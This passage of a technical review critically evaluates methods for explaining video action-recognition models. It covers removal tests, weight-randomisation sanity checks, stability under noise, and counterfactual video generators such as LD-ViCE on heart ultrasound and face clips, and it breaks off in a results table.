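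MambaLRP ranks patches best on all three datasets. READ ranks frames best on COIN and, by a small margin, on Kinetics-400. With the smallest version of VideoMamba, however, MambaLRP ranks frames best too, so READ's advantage depends on model size.

The random and centre maps are controls that help interpret the scores. A random map scores slightly below zero because the model sees between 1/16 and 14/16 of the clip during insertion, but between 2/16 and 15/16 during deletion. The centre map scores 0.101 for patches on Something-Something V2, half the score of integrated gradients, again because the action tends to be in the middle of the picture. On COIN it scores close to zero. The same score can therefore mean different things on different datasets, and readers can't tell what it means if a paper leaves out such controls.

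COIN also labels when each step of a procedure takes place. READ's top frame fell within the labeled step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on model size, compared with 44% to 52% for random maps and 18% to 37% for Layer-CAM. Layer-CAM probably did worse than chance because it tends to highlight the first frame. These results cover only videos that were still available, as 7,587 of the 10,526 on the download list were not.

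### When the replacement changes the verdict

VideoMamba accepts sequences of any length, so a test can drop patches from the input instead of replacing them. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one test that replaced the hidden patches with an average value and another that dropped them. They also varied how strongly READ reduces scores where layers disagree. On Kinetics-400, a weaker reduction improved the joint ranking of patches across space and time when the test replaced patches (standardised difference +2.9), but worsened it when the test dropped them (−5.9). The model and clips were the same in both tests, so which map was rated more faithful depended on how the test removed patches.

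Dropping patches also distorts the video, because it shortens the clip and puts distant moments next to each other. A difference between two maps is more convincing if it holds under both kinds of removal, appears in both deletion and insertion tests, and is large compared with a random map and a centre map. MambaLRP and READ pass most of these checks against older methods. The separate masks of Vasu and colleagues pass the deletion test on EPIC-Kitchens, but nobody has yet tested their frame rankings with a different filler.

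Even when a removal test passes every check, it measures only the effect of a piece of the clip being present or absent. If TSM still answered "wash" on a frozen clip, that would show that it could give this answer without the movement, but not whether it relied on the tap, the water or the sink. Hiding the tap would leave a blurred patch over the sink, which doesn't occur in a real kitchen. A realistic clip of the same sink with the tap turned off would be a more informative comparison.

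## Tests of stability under noise, small changes and randomised weights

Varshney and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) on robustness to noise, but that study tested randomised networks, not noisy pictures. The word "robustness" covers at least three properties in this literature:

| Property | What the researcher changes | What should happen |
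|---|---|---|
| Stability of the explanation | The clip, slightly, so that the prediction stays the same | The explanation stays nearly the same |
| Dependence on the weights | The model's learned weights, by making them random | The explanation changes |
| Robustness of the model | The clip, with noise or another disturbance | The prediction stays correct |

A method can have one property without the others. The fixed centre map, for example, is perfectly stable but doesn't depend on the weights. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) tested nine explanation methods on networks that classify time series, such as sensor readings. They scored each method in six ways, including stability and dependence on the weights. The scores were largely uncorrelated, and no method was consistently the best.

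### A formula for stability

Let $E(x)$ be the explanation for clip $x$, and $f_c(x)$ the model's confidence in the class it predicts for that clip. One way to measure instability is to look for the small change $\delta$ that alters the explanation most:

$$I(x)=\max_{\delta}\frac{\lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x)\rVert}{\lVert E(x)\rVert}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le r,\;\; |f_c(x+\delta)-f_c(x)|\le\epsilon$$

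Here $r$ limits the size of the change to the clip, and $\epsilon$ limits the change in confidence. A perfectly stable explanation scores 0. The formula adapts max-sensitivity, which *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) applies to still images. The published formula has no limit on the change in confidence, although the paper says that the prediction and confidences should stay similar. The limit is needed because the predicted label can stay the same even when the evidence for it changes a lot. If noise lowers the confidence in "archery" from 0.9 to 0.4, a faithful map may have to change.

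Nobody can try every $\delta$, so researchers usually draw some at random and keep the largest difference. The true maximum may be higher, and results from studies with different numbers of draws aren't strictly comparable.

### The larger of two frame scores

An explanation can be unstable even if the model is not. Suppose a model scores each of two frames and outputs the larger score. In one version of a clip the scores are 1.00 and 1.01, and in a slightly altered version they are 1.01 and 1.00. The output is 1.01 both times, but an explanation that highlights the frame with the larger score would switch from the second frame to the first.

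| Explanation | Scores 1.00 and 1.01 | Scores 1.01 and 1.00 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1.41 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.00 | 1.41 |
| SmoothGrad (noise of 0.1) | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Shapley value | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.02 |

The last column gives the formula's ratio for this one change. The leave-one-out and Shapley rows assume that a missing frame scores 0.

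The gradient is nonzero only for the second frame in the first version and only for the first frame in the second version. Both gradients are correct, since a tiny change to the lower-scoring frame would not affect the output. The model is robust because its output can never change by more than the larger of the two score changes. Leave-one-out values barely change in absolute terms, but software often rescales a heat map to full brightness before displaying it, which would make them appear to jump as much as the gradient.

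SmoothGrad and Shapley values are much steadier here because they account for what would happen if the other frame had the higher score. However, they don't show that only one frame currently sets the output. Most viewers would probably accept that, since it is more useful to know that either frame would be enough.

Near-duplicate frames make such ties common in video. Wijayasingha searched Something-Something V2 clips for sufficient frame sets and found an average of 3.6 separate sets per clip for V-JEPA 2 and 1.9 for TimeSformer. But redundancy alone doesn't make a gradient jump. A model that averaged the two scores would always give each frame a gradient of 1/2. The gradient jumps when a model selects among its inputs, as max-pooling layers do, so the example proves that instability is possible but not that it is frequent.

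Redundancy can be hard to interpret, as in a study of heart ultrasound. Ejection fraction depends on two moments, when the ventricle is fullest and when it is emptiest. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) reports that removing two of a clip's 32 frames left the model unaffected. The parts of the clip containing the two defining frames received 0.985 times the attribution that an even spread would give, and the paper concludes that the attribution spreads across all the frames. If the figure is an average over clips, it would also be close to 1 if the map picked out an arbitrary frame in each clip. An even map and an unstable one could therefore get the same score, and only a test on slightly altered clips would distinguish them.

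### What studies of still images found

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) tested popular explanation methods by making small changes to inputs that had little or no effect on the predictions. For most of the methods, the explanations changed significantly. Methods that work by altering the input were less stable than gradient methods, the reverse of what the two-frame example might suggest. The input-altering methods may be less stable because many of them rely on a random sample of altered inputs.

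The paper also considers whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. Suppose a classifier relies partly on background noise. If the aim is only to understand the classifier, the explanation should include the noisy pixels, even if they make the map erratic. The paper argues for leaving them out if the aim is also to understand what the classifier is modelling.

Saliency maps can also be manipulated deliberately. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies that did this, and it is possible without changing the model's prediction. A map from someone with an interest in the result is therefore weak evidence of what the model used. Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem than ordinary noise, but it doesn't show how much maps vary without interference.

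### Randomised weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compared the new saliency map with the original at each stage. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a map hardly changes in either test, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

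Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test with randomised weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map whether the weights were trained or random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Yet when Raatikainen and Rahtu correlated maps for consecutive frames, guided backpropagation was also the least stable method on ResNet50. The results came from different networks, but together they suggest that a method's maps can change greatly after a tiny camera movement and hardly at all when random weights replace the trained ones.

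For integrated gradients, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised if the comparison included the signs of the scores, but the maps remained similar if it used only their sizes. A bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers were randomised. The method multiplies a gradient by the difference between the input and a neutral baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, every network will therefore produce a map in the shape of the digit.

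### The reply from Yona and Greenfeld

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result of the randomised-weights test depends on the images used. If an image contains only a digit, a map for the trained network should highlight the digit. A network with random weights may also respond to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps can then look alike even if the explanation method is working properly.

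They therefore designed tasks in which the correct label depended on only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's. In another task, each image combined two photographs, but the label referred to only one. For an image that combined an espresso and a baboon and was labelled as espresso, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map covered both.

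Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the model. On the ordinary photographs in the original study, though, a viewer still couldn't tell the method's map for a trained network from its map for one with random weights. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between methods, because plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass on the new tasks.

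Later work still uses the weight-randomisation test but concludes less from a failure. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good explanation should depend on the weights, but argues that a method can fail for other reasons. Some of the input's structure survives the randomisation, which can keep similarity scores high. For that reason, *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits structural similarity, one of the original measures, when it runs the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the test as necessary but not sufficient.

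### The same test on video networks

Uchiyama and colleagues applied the test to their moving-patch method on the 3D network R3D. They randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output, and report that this destroyed the saliency maps. They show this in a figure and give no similarity scores, so the result supports their method but doesn't allow a comparison with other methods.

Trędowicz and colleagues randomised all of VideoMamba's weights at once and correlated the maps from before and after. They also compared the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up and, in a separate run, with the map for a class picked at random. The table shows the results for the small model on Something-Something V2. Low correlations are better in every column.

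| Map | Trained and random weights | Predicted and runner-up class | Predicted and random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.32 | – |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| READ | 0.06 | 0.45 | −0.03 |

The maps from all four methods clearly depend on the model's weights, at least for VideoMamba. For the three methods that Trędowicz and colleagues tested on every dataset and model size, the correlation never exceeded 0.1.

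The last column is more troubling for Layer-CAM, whose map had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.77 with the map for a random class in all nine combinations of dataset and model size. Someone looking at the map would therefore learn little about why the model chose one action over another. MambaLRP's maps were similar for the runner-up but not for a random class, which may be reasonable because the runner-up is often a similar action that shares much of the evidence.

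A map can pass the randomised-weights test and still be wrong. Layer-CAM passed on Kinetics-400 even though its highest-scoring frame was usually the first one, whatever the clip showed. The differences between 0.01 and 0.06 also don't justify preferring one method over another, which is consistent with Yona and Greenfeld's view that the test is weak.

The good result for integrated gradients may also depend on the signs of the scores. The correlation probably took account of signs, and if so, the result repeats what Adebayo and colleagues found on photographs, and a heat map that shows only the sizes of the scores could still look much the same after randomisation. Neither video study included guided backpropagation, which did worst on photographs, although Hiley and colleagues had applied it to video.

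### Attention and confidence in colour estimation

Some video models produce their own saliency weights as part of making a prediction. Rizzo, Conati and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models*, tested such weights in models that estimate the colour of the light in a video's last frame, which a camera needs to correct the picture. The dataset had 600 phone videos, each 3 to 17 frames long. Each model combined an image network with a recurrent one.

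Rizzo and colleagues compared two kinds of weights. A separate module computes attention weights, while confidence weights are an extra output of the layers that analyse the image. They built models with attention, with confidence, and with confidence over space and attention over time. They tested each design over space, over time and over both, nine models in total.

An easier test replaced each model's saliency weights with random ones. The error rose significantly in all nine models, by more than one standard deviation, so the models were using their saliency weights.

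The harder test was meant to show whether the weights carry information about how pixels or frames relate to one another. Rizzo and colleagues built a weaker model by replacing the layers that combine pixels or frames with simple linear layers, then gave it saliency weights from the full model. The borrowed weights passed if they gave the weaker model a lower error than its own weights did, and a lower error than the full model had with random weights.

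| Saliency weights | Over space | Over time | Over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Confidence | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Confidence over space, attention over time | Passed | Failed | Failed |

No attention-only map passed, nor did any map that covered only time. Rizzo and colleagues suggest that maps over time focus on very few frames and discard useful detail, so the model may learn to ignore them. They also suggest that attention models have enough extra parameters to do well without using their attention weights.

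Those explanations fit poorly with the easier test, in which random weights increased the error of every model. The harder test also measures whether one model's weights are useful to another, and a map could describe its own model accurately without helping a model with different layers. The failures are a reason to distrust temporal attention maps, but they don't prove that the maps are unfaithful. Rizzo and colleagues acknowledge that one task and one dataset are too few to generalise from, and they did not measure whether the maps stay the same when the video changes slightly.

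### Noise, compression and the choice of frames

Researchers have tested how well video models themselves cope with noise. *Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (2022) tested models on perturbed versions of four action datasets, including Kinetics-400 and Something-Something V2, at several levels of severity. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested four models, including V-JEPA 2, on 1,738 Something-Something V2 clips with noise, frozen frames, reversal and several kinds of shuffling. All four tolerated the reordering of whole segments fairly well, but interleaving the frames made VideoMAEv2's accuracy collapse.

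These measurements describe the target model, but they affect a stability test because a clip only counts if the model's prediction stays the same after the disturbance. A fragile model may leave few usable clips, and those will tend to be the easy ones, so its explanations could appear more stable than they are. Fragility causes a different problem for counterfactual videos, because changes too small to explain anything can flip the model's label.

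Noise also affects video models differently from image models. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) trained a 3D ResNet-18 on clips with added Gaussian noise, a technique that generally makes image models more robust. The video model became less accurate on clean clips and less robust to 10 of 12 kinds of corruption. The paper suggests that fresh noise in every frame adds false temporal information. A stability test therefore needs to specify whether the noise changes from frame to frame or stays fixed, like dirt on a lens. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* uses both kinds of noise, but it compares predictions and internal representations, not explanations.

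There seem to be no published measurements of how much a video classifier's saliency maps change under noise or compression when its prediction stays the same. The effect of shifting the frame sampling, for example from frames 1, 5 and 9 of a recording to frames 2, 6 and 10, also seems to be untested. A viewer would hardly notice this shift, but if something is moving fast, many pixels change a lot. The change could then exceed the limit $r$ in the formula, and the maps would need correcting for motion before being compared.

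The noisy datasets for testing models would make part of this work easy. Researchers could compute a map for each clean clip and its noisy copy, discard the pairs in which the model's confidence changed by more than $\epsilon$, and compare the maps in the remaining pairs. They would also need the test with randomised weights, because a map that always highlights the centre of the frame would get a perfect stability score.

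### From still images to video

The criticism about noise is therefore based almost entirely on studies of still images. Even the closest results on video, from Raatikainen and Rahtu, are for image classifiers.

The image studies give good reason to think that explanations of video models can be unstable, because video networks use many of the same operations. The two-frame example shows that taking a maximum is enough to cause instability. But the image studies cannot show how often this happens in video, or which methods are least stable. Video has more near-ties between frames, which could make gradients less stable. On the other hand, Grad-CAM's map for R3D has only 16 cells for the whole clip, so fine noise may largely average out. Findings about images can also reverse in video, as the noise-training result did when researchers tested it there.

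The inference is even weaker for the claim that saliency maps do not depend on the model's weights. On photographs, that was true of particular methods and tasks. On VideoMamba, every method that Trędowicz and colleagues tested depended strongly on the weights.

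## Counterfactual videos: from selected regions to diffusion models

LD-ViCE, by Varshney and colleagues, generates counterfactual videos using the target model's gradients. Its paper describes and criticizes four earlier methods, but only one was designed to explain a trained video classifier. Some of the criticism is therefore about a task the other three were not designed for.

### Regions and phrases

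*Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (Kanehira, Takemoto and colleagues, 2018) explains why a classifier chose one action over another. For a clip labelled "pole vault", the method can explain why the label isn't "long jump" by giving the phrase "using pole" and marking the pole in the video. The marked region is a tube, with at most one box per frame, that can follow a moving object.

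The method freezes the classifier and adds a small module that reads its inner features. For each class $c$ and attribute $s$, the module produces a map $m_{cs}$ of how strongly each position in each frame suggests the two together. The score of a tube $R$ compares the predicted class $c_+$ with the rejected class $c_-$:

$$y=\sigma\Big(\sum_{(i,j,t)\in R}\big[m_{c_+s}(i,j,t)-m_{c_-s}(i,j,t)\big]\Big)$$

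The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. The method finds the best tube without trying them all by working through the frames in order. At each position, it extends the best tube from a neighbouring position in the previous frame, or starts a new one if that tube's total is negative.

Kanehira and colleagues tested this on the 16 classes of the Olympic Sports dataset and on 24 classes of UCF101, after crowdworkers had labelled the clips with attributes. Hiding the tube lowered the probability of the predicted class in 89% of cases on Olympic Sports and 88% on UCF101. The baselines lowered it in 76% of cases by hiding the centre of the picture and in 68% by hiding a box around the actor. The rejected class was also among the three whose probability rose most when the tube was hidden in 62% of cases on Olympic Sports and 64% on UCF101, against 45% for the baselines. The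 tubes therefore carry some information about the particular pair of classes, unlike Layer-CAM's maps for VideoMamba, which looked much the same for a random class.

The phrases are less reliable. Kanehira and colleagues found that the phrase matched the attribute of the annotated box that overlapped most with the tube in only 13% and 14% of cases, compared with 2% for random attributes. The module also learns its attributes from people's labels, so it could name a pole because the classifier's features contain one, even if the classifier doesn't use it.

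Varshney and colleagues object that the method can only mask or retrieve what is already in the clip, and this does limit what it explains. Erasing the pole from a pole vault, for example, doesn't turn the clip into a long jump. The masking test also counts any drop in probability, even one that leaves the label unchanged.

### D'ARTAGNAN

*D'ARTAGNAN* (Reynaud, Vlontzos and colleagues, 2022) starts from the clinical question of what a patient's heart ultrasound would look like if the ejection fraction were different. For example, a ventricle that holds 120 ml at its fullest and 48 ml at its emptiest has an ejection fraction of 60%. To lower that to 35%, the new video must show the same ventricle still holding 78 ml at its emptiest.

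D'ARTAGNAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes videos while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator has two branches with shared weights. One receives the original video with its true ejection fraction and has to reproduce the video. The other receives the same video with a different ejection fraction. No recording exists of the same heart with that ejection fraction, so a frozen regression network estimates the ejection fraction of the output, and the training penalises any difference from the requested value.

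A predictive model guided D'ARTAGNAN, but only during training. For the evaluation, Reynaud and colleagues generated 100 versions of each video and kept the one whose estimated ejection fraction was closest to the target. The selected versions still missed the target by an average of 15.7 percentage points. If the 100 estimates for a video had been scattered around the target, the closest would have been near it, so most versions probably missed in the same direction. A likely reason is that the generator received the original heartbeat as input and reproduced too much of it.

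### Cascaded diffusion from a single frame

The same group's next method removed that heartbeat from the input. Reynaud, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Conditioned Cascaded Video Diffusion Models for Precise Echocardiogram Synthesis*, used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Given a real video $y$ and added noise $n$ of strength $\sigma$, the denoiser $D$ learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(y+n;\sigma)-y\rVert_2^2$$

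To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. In the largest version, the first stage generates 16 frames of 56 by 56 pixels, and three more stages increase this to 64 frames of 112 by 112. Each stage receives the requested ejection fraction as a number and one randomly chosen frame of the patient's video.

That frame shows the anatomy but not how far the ventricle contracts, so the model can generate the requested motion. The average error fell to 3.8 points. But the output is a new heartbeat in a similar-looking heart rather than an edit of the original clip. The speckle, the grainy texture of ultrasound, also differs throughout, so a viewer comparing the two clips cannot easily tell which differences changed the prediction.

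Three clinicians judged 57% of the one-stage version's counterfactual videos to be real, compared with 64% of genuine videos, so the counterfactuals looked fairly convincing.

Another aim was to create training data for rare ejection fractions, but the generated data helped only when real data were scarce. With 790 training videos, replacing about half with generated ones to balance the dataset raised a regression model's R² (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) from 0.56 to 0.59. The same procedure lowered R² from 0.73 to 0.69 with 1,580 videos, and from 0.77 to 0.75 with 3,950.

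### Fake news without counterfactual videos

The first version of the LD-ViCE paper incorrectly says that this cascade and a method for detecting fake news both use diffusion models guided by text prompts. The cascade deliberately replaced text with a number, and the fake-news method does not generate videos.

In the second work, Zong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Guided Fine-grained Counterfactual Inference for Short Video Fake News Detection*, train a detector for posts that combine video, sound and text. "Text-guided" means that a network trained on the text teaches the networks for video and audio. Such a detector may pick up misleading cues, such as the word "real" in a comment. To counter this, the method takes the feature vector $x_0$ that represents a post, adds noise to it, and subtracts one prediction from the other:

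$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \hat p=p(x_0)-p(x_t)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original vector remains. Training pushes the difference $\hat p$ towards the correct label, so the detector is not rewarded for an answer it would also give on the noised vector.

On posts split by date, the full system was 92.0% accurate, compared with 86.3% without this step. This supports using the method to train a detector. But the "counterfactual" is a list of numbers with noise added, which nobody can watch, so it is closer to the blanked frames of a removal test than to an altered video. *Medical Video Diagnosis via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) generates images of tissue under different disease states, but again to improve a diagnosis rather than explain a classifier.

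### Does the target model need to steer?

Varshney and colleagues criticize these two works mainly for using the target model to evaluate the result but not to guide its generation. This criticism doesn't fit Zong and colleagues, who had no finished model to explain and no generated video to evaluate. It is nearly right about the cascade, although there the regression model also chose the best of three videos. That choice helps considerably. If the three errors were independent and normally distributed around zero, keeping the smallest would cut the average error by more than half. But choosing among finished videos cannot add a change that none of them contains.

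This criticism matters for explanation because a generator trained on labelled videos learns everything that tends to occur with a label. Suppose that most patients with weak hearts in the training data were scanned on an older, grainier machine. When given a low ejection fraction as input, the generator might make the heart contract less and also add grain. If the prediction then falls, we can't tell from the video whether the target model responded to the weaker contraction or the grain. A method that follows the target model's gradient is pushed towards adding grain only if grain lowers the prediction.

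Steering could do harm when a doctor asks how a patient's scan would look with a weaker heart. If the target model has learned to rely on grain, its gradient would add grain to the generated scan. *Back to the Feature* accordingly treats generating counterfactuals and explaining models as separate tasks. The cascade's lack of steering is a good reason not to use it as an explanation, but it was not a design mistake.

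### How LD-ViCE works

LD-ViCE builds on CogVideoX, a diffusion model that generates video from text. CogVideoX works on a latent, a compressed version of the video. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ produces the latent and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns it back into frames. LD-ViCE first encodes the original clip $x$ and adds noise to it:

$$z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,\mathcal{E}(x)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon$$

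The main experiments use $T=15$ noise steps, and the clip keeps much of its layout. LD-ViCE then removes the noise in the same number of steps. At each step, the diffusion model produces a slightly cleaner latent $\tilde z_{t-1}$ and also guesses the completely clean latent $v_t$. The method decodes this guess, since a target model trained on clean video may respond erratically to noise, and runs the target model $f$ on the result. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction is from the target $y'$, and its gradient shifts the latent:

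$$g_t=\nabla_{v_t}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathcal{D}(v_t)),\,y'\big),\qquad \kappa_t=\sqrt{1/\bar\alpha_t-1},\qquad z_{t-1}=\tilde z_{t-1}-\lambda\,\kappa_t\,g_t$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the push. The factor $\kappa_t$ makes the push stronger when there is more noise, with a value of 1 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ and 0.33 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$. After the last step, the decoder produces the counterfactual video $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$.

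An optional clean-up, called RA in the paper, tries to separate the target model's influence from the side effects of adding and removing noise. LD-ViCE denoises the same $z_T$ again without the gradient, which gives a reference video $x_{\mathrm{den}}$. It adds up the differences between the two videos over the three colour channels, keeps the counterfactual pixel where the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and restores the original pixel elsewhere:

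$$M=\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{c=1}^{3}|x_{\mathrm{cf}}-x_{\mathrm{den}}|>\tau\Big],\qquad x_{\mathrm{final}}=M\odot x_{\mathrm{cf}}+(1-M)\odot x$$

A difference of 0.01 in each channel adds up to 0.03, which is above the paper's threshold of 0.02 for ultrasound but below its threshold of 0.10 for faces.

The standard definition of a counterfactual explanation includes a penalty for distance from the original, but these steps do not. The changes stay small only because the noise is limited and the clean-up removes faint differences, so the procedure does not guarantee a minimal change, which is its stated aim.

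The text prompt also names the target, for example an ejection fraction of 35, so the change might have come from what the generator had learned about weak hearts rather than from the gradient. But Varshney and colleagues repeated the experiment with an empty prompt and got practically the same accuracy, which is good evidence that the gradient changes the prediction.

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that following a classifier's gradient alone often produces adversarial changes that mean nothing to a person. Their method for still images, on which LD-ViCE partly draws, compares the gradient in each patch with the direction in which the diffusion model itself would move towards the target class, and discards that patch's gradient if the two differ too much. The first version of LD-ViCE instead averaged gradients over noisy copies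 of the video, as SmoothGrad does. The revised version appears to have dropped the averaging and has no filter in its place.

Leaving out the filter can help when the target model relies on an odd cue, such as the grain in the earlier example, because the filter could discard the change that would reveal that cue.

### The ultrasound results

The revised paper compares LD-ViCE with the earlier methods on EchoNet-Dynamic. RMSE is the root mean squared error, in percentage points of ejection fraction. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

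| Method | Frames | Seconds per video | R² | RMSE | Implied spread of the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'ARTAGNAN | 64 | 1 | 0.51 | 18.4 | 26 |
| Cascade, one stage | 16 | 62 | 0.64 | 12.2 | 20 |
| Cascade, two stages | 64 | 146 | 0.89 | 6.69 | 20 |
| Cascade, four stages | 64 | 279 | 0.93 | 5.26 | 20 |
| LD-ViCE | 16 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.55 | – |
| LD-ViCE with clean-up | 16 | 8 | 0.86 | 4.14 | 11 |

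LD-ViCE has an R² of 1.00 and takes 7 seconds, compared with 0.93 and 279 seconds for the four-stage cascade. LD-ViCE is faster, but by less than these times suggest, because the four-stage cascade generates four times as many frames. The one-stage cascade generates 16 frames, like LD-ViCE, and takes 62 seconds, about nine times as long. Differences in hardware may account for part of the gap, since Varshney and colleagues copied the earlier times from the original papers. However, the times are for a single video, and the cascade needed three for each result it reported, so the gap per result could be larger.

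R² is harder to compare, because it depends on how widely the targets vary. If $s$ is their standard deviation,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{s^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

For the four-stage cascade, $s=5.26/\sqrt{0.07}\approx 20$, which matches its random targets between 15% and 85%. For LD-ViCE with clean-up, $s=4.14/\sqrt{0.14}\approx 11$. (The main LD-ViCE result cannot be used here because its R² rounds to 1.) LD-ViCE had only two targets, 35% for hearts with normal function and 60% for the others. Two values 25 points apart can have a standard deviation of at most 12.5, and it would be about 11 if roughly a quarter of the clips had one target and the rest had the other.

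The cascade's targets were therefore almost twice as spread out, which puts LD-ViCE at a disadvantage because the same error gives a lower R² when the targets are closer together. With LD-ViCE's spread, the four-stage cascade's error would give an R² of about 0.77 instead of 0.93. With the cascade's spread, LD-ViCE with clean-up would get about 0.96 instead of 0.86. Judged by R² alone, the cleaned-up videos seem to hit their targets less accurately than the cascade's, although their RMSE is lower.

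RMSE avoids this problem, but the targets still differed in difficulty. Ejection fractions of 35% and 60% are common enough for a generator and a regression model to have trained on many examples. The cascade also had to produce values near 15% and 85%, which are rare. Varshney and colleagues trained their own copy of the regression model because the original weights were not available, so each method's score came from a different model.

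A more basic difference is that LD-ViCE pushes each video towards the target using the gradient of the same model that then scores it, whereas the cascade never received that gradient. The near-perfect score shows that the optimisation works, which a counterfactual explanation needs, but an adversarial perturbation could score just as well. LD-ViCE also reached 1.00 with a version of CogVideoX that had no further training on heart ultrasound. Varshney and colleagues present this as a sign that any video diffusion model would work, but it could equally mean that reaching the target requires little knowledge of how hearts move.

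They chose the number of steps and the strength of the push on the same 1,288 clips used for the final results. With 5 steps and a slightly weaker push, R² was 0.81 and RMSE 4.87. Accuracy rose steadily with both settings, so reusing the clips probably made little difference to the main result, though separate clips would have been better.

### A consistency score that favours frozen video

LD-ViCE's claim to temporal coherence rests largely on one number. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions, and it turns a picture into a list of numbers, $\phi$, that describes its content. For a video with frames $x_1,\dots,x_F$, the score is the average similarity of neighbouring frames:

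$$\mathrm{TC}=\frac{1}{F-1}\sum_{k=1}^{F-1}\frac{\phi(x_k)^{\top}\phi(x_{k+1})}{\lVert\phi(x_k)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x_{k+1})\rVert}$$

LD-ViCE scores about 0.95 for temporal coherence on ultrasound and 0.96 on faces. Varshney and colleagues say that the cascade has poor temporal coherence because it works from a single frame. But they report no coherence scores for any earlier method, so their comparison does not show that LD-ViCE is more coherent. They also give no score for the original recordings, which readers would need to judge whether 0.95 is high for a beating heart.

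A frozen video scores exactly 1, so a video of a heart that never beats would score higher than LD-ViCE's videos. Playing a video backwards doesn't change the score, since the similarity of two frames is the same in either order. A video that flickered between two frames with a similarity of 0.95 would match LD-ViCE's result.

Across the settings tested on ultrasound, the score stayed at 0.95 while the RMSE fell from 4.87 to 0.55. Varshney and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger guidance leaves the motion intact. But changing the ejection fraction *should* change the heart's motion, so the constant score may only mean that CLIP is barely sensitive to that change.

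D'ARTAGNAN used a more informative check, though only for a few examples. It outlined the ventricle in each frame with a segmentation network and plotted the ventricle's area over time. The same plot for LD-ViCE would show whether a heart with a predicted ejection fraction of 35% actually contracts less. Its precision would be limited by the frame rate, because 8 frames per second gives only about six frames per beat at 75 beats a minute, and these may miss the moments when the ventricle is fullest and emptiest. Reynaud and colleagues believe that their 64-frame cascades were more accurate than the 16-frame one because they captured those moments better.

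### What the autoencoder and the clean-up change

CogVideoX's encoder and decoder alter a clip even when nothing is changed in between. They were not trained on medical images, and they remove fine detail from ultrasound. Varshney and colleagues report that the target model is less accurate on videos that have only been encoded and decoded.

The detail lost in encoding and decoding a clip complicates the explanation. Suppose the model predicts 62% for the original clip, 55% after encoding and decoding, and 35% for the counterfactual. Seven points of the 27-point drop then come from lost detail, not the requested change. A viewer comparing the original with the counterfactual sees both kinds of difference at once.

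The lost detail appears to be the larger of the two effects. Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares the statistics of two sets of videos, using features from the action-recognition network I3D, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. LD-ViCE's ultrasound counterfactuals have an FVD of 412 from the originals, but only 47 from originals passed through the encoder and decoder. Comparing each counterfactual with its re-encoded original would be an easy way to separate the two effects.

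The clean-up restores much of the original detail and reduces the distance from 412 to 101, but it also reduces accuracy, raising the RMSE from 0.55 to 4.14. The same trade-off appears on FERV39k, a set of face clips with seven emotion labels, where the target model is a vision transformer adapted to video. The table gives results for 7,847 test clips, each with a random target emotion. SSIM measures how similar two pictures are in structure and is 1 when they are identical. FID is the counterpart of FVD for single frames.

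| Clean-up threshold | Flip rate | SSIM (higher is closer) | FID (lower is closer) | FVD (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clean-up | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.19 | 28.1 |
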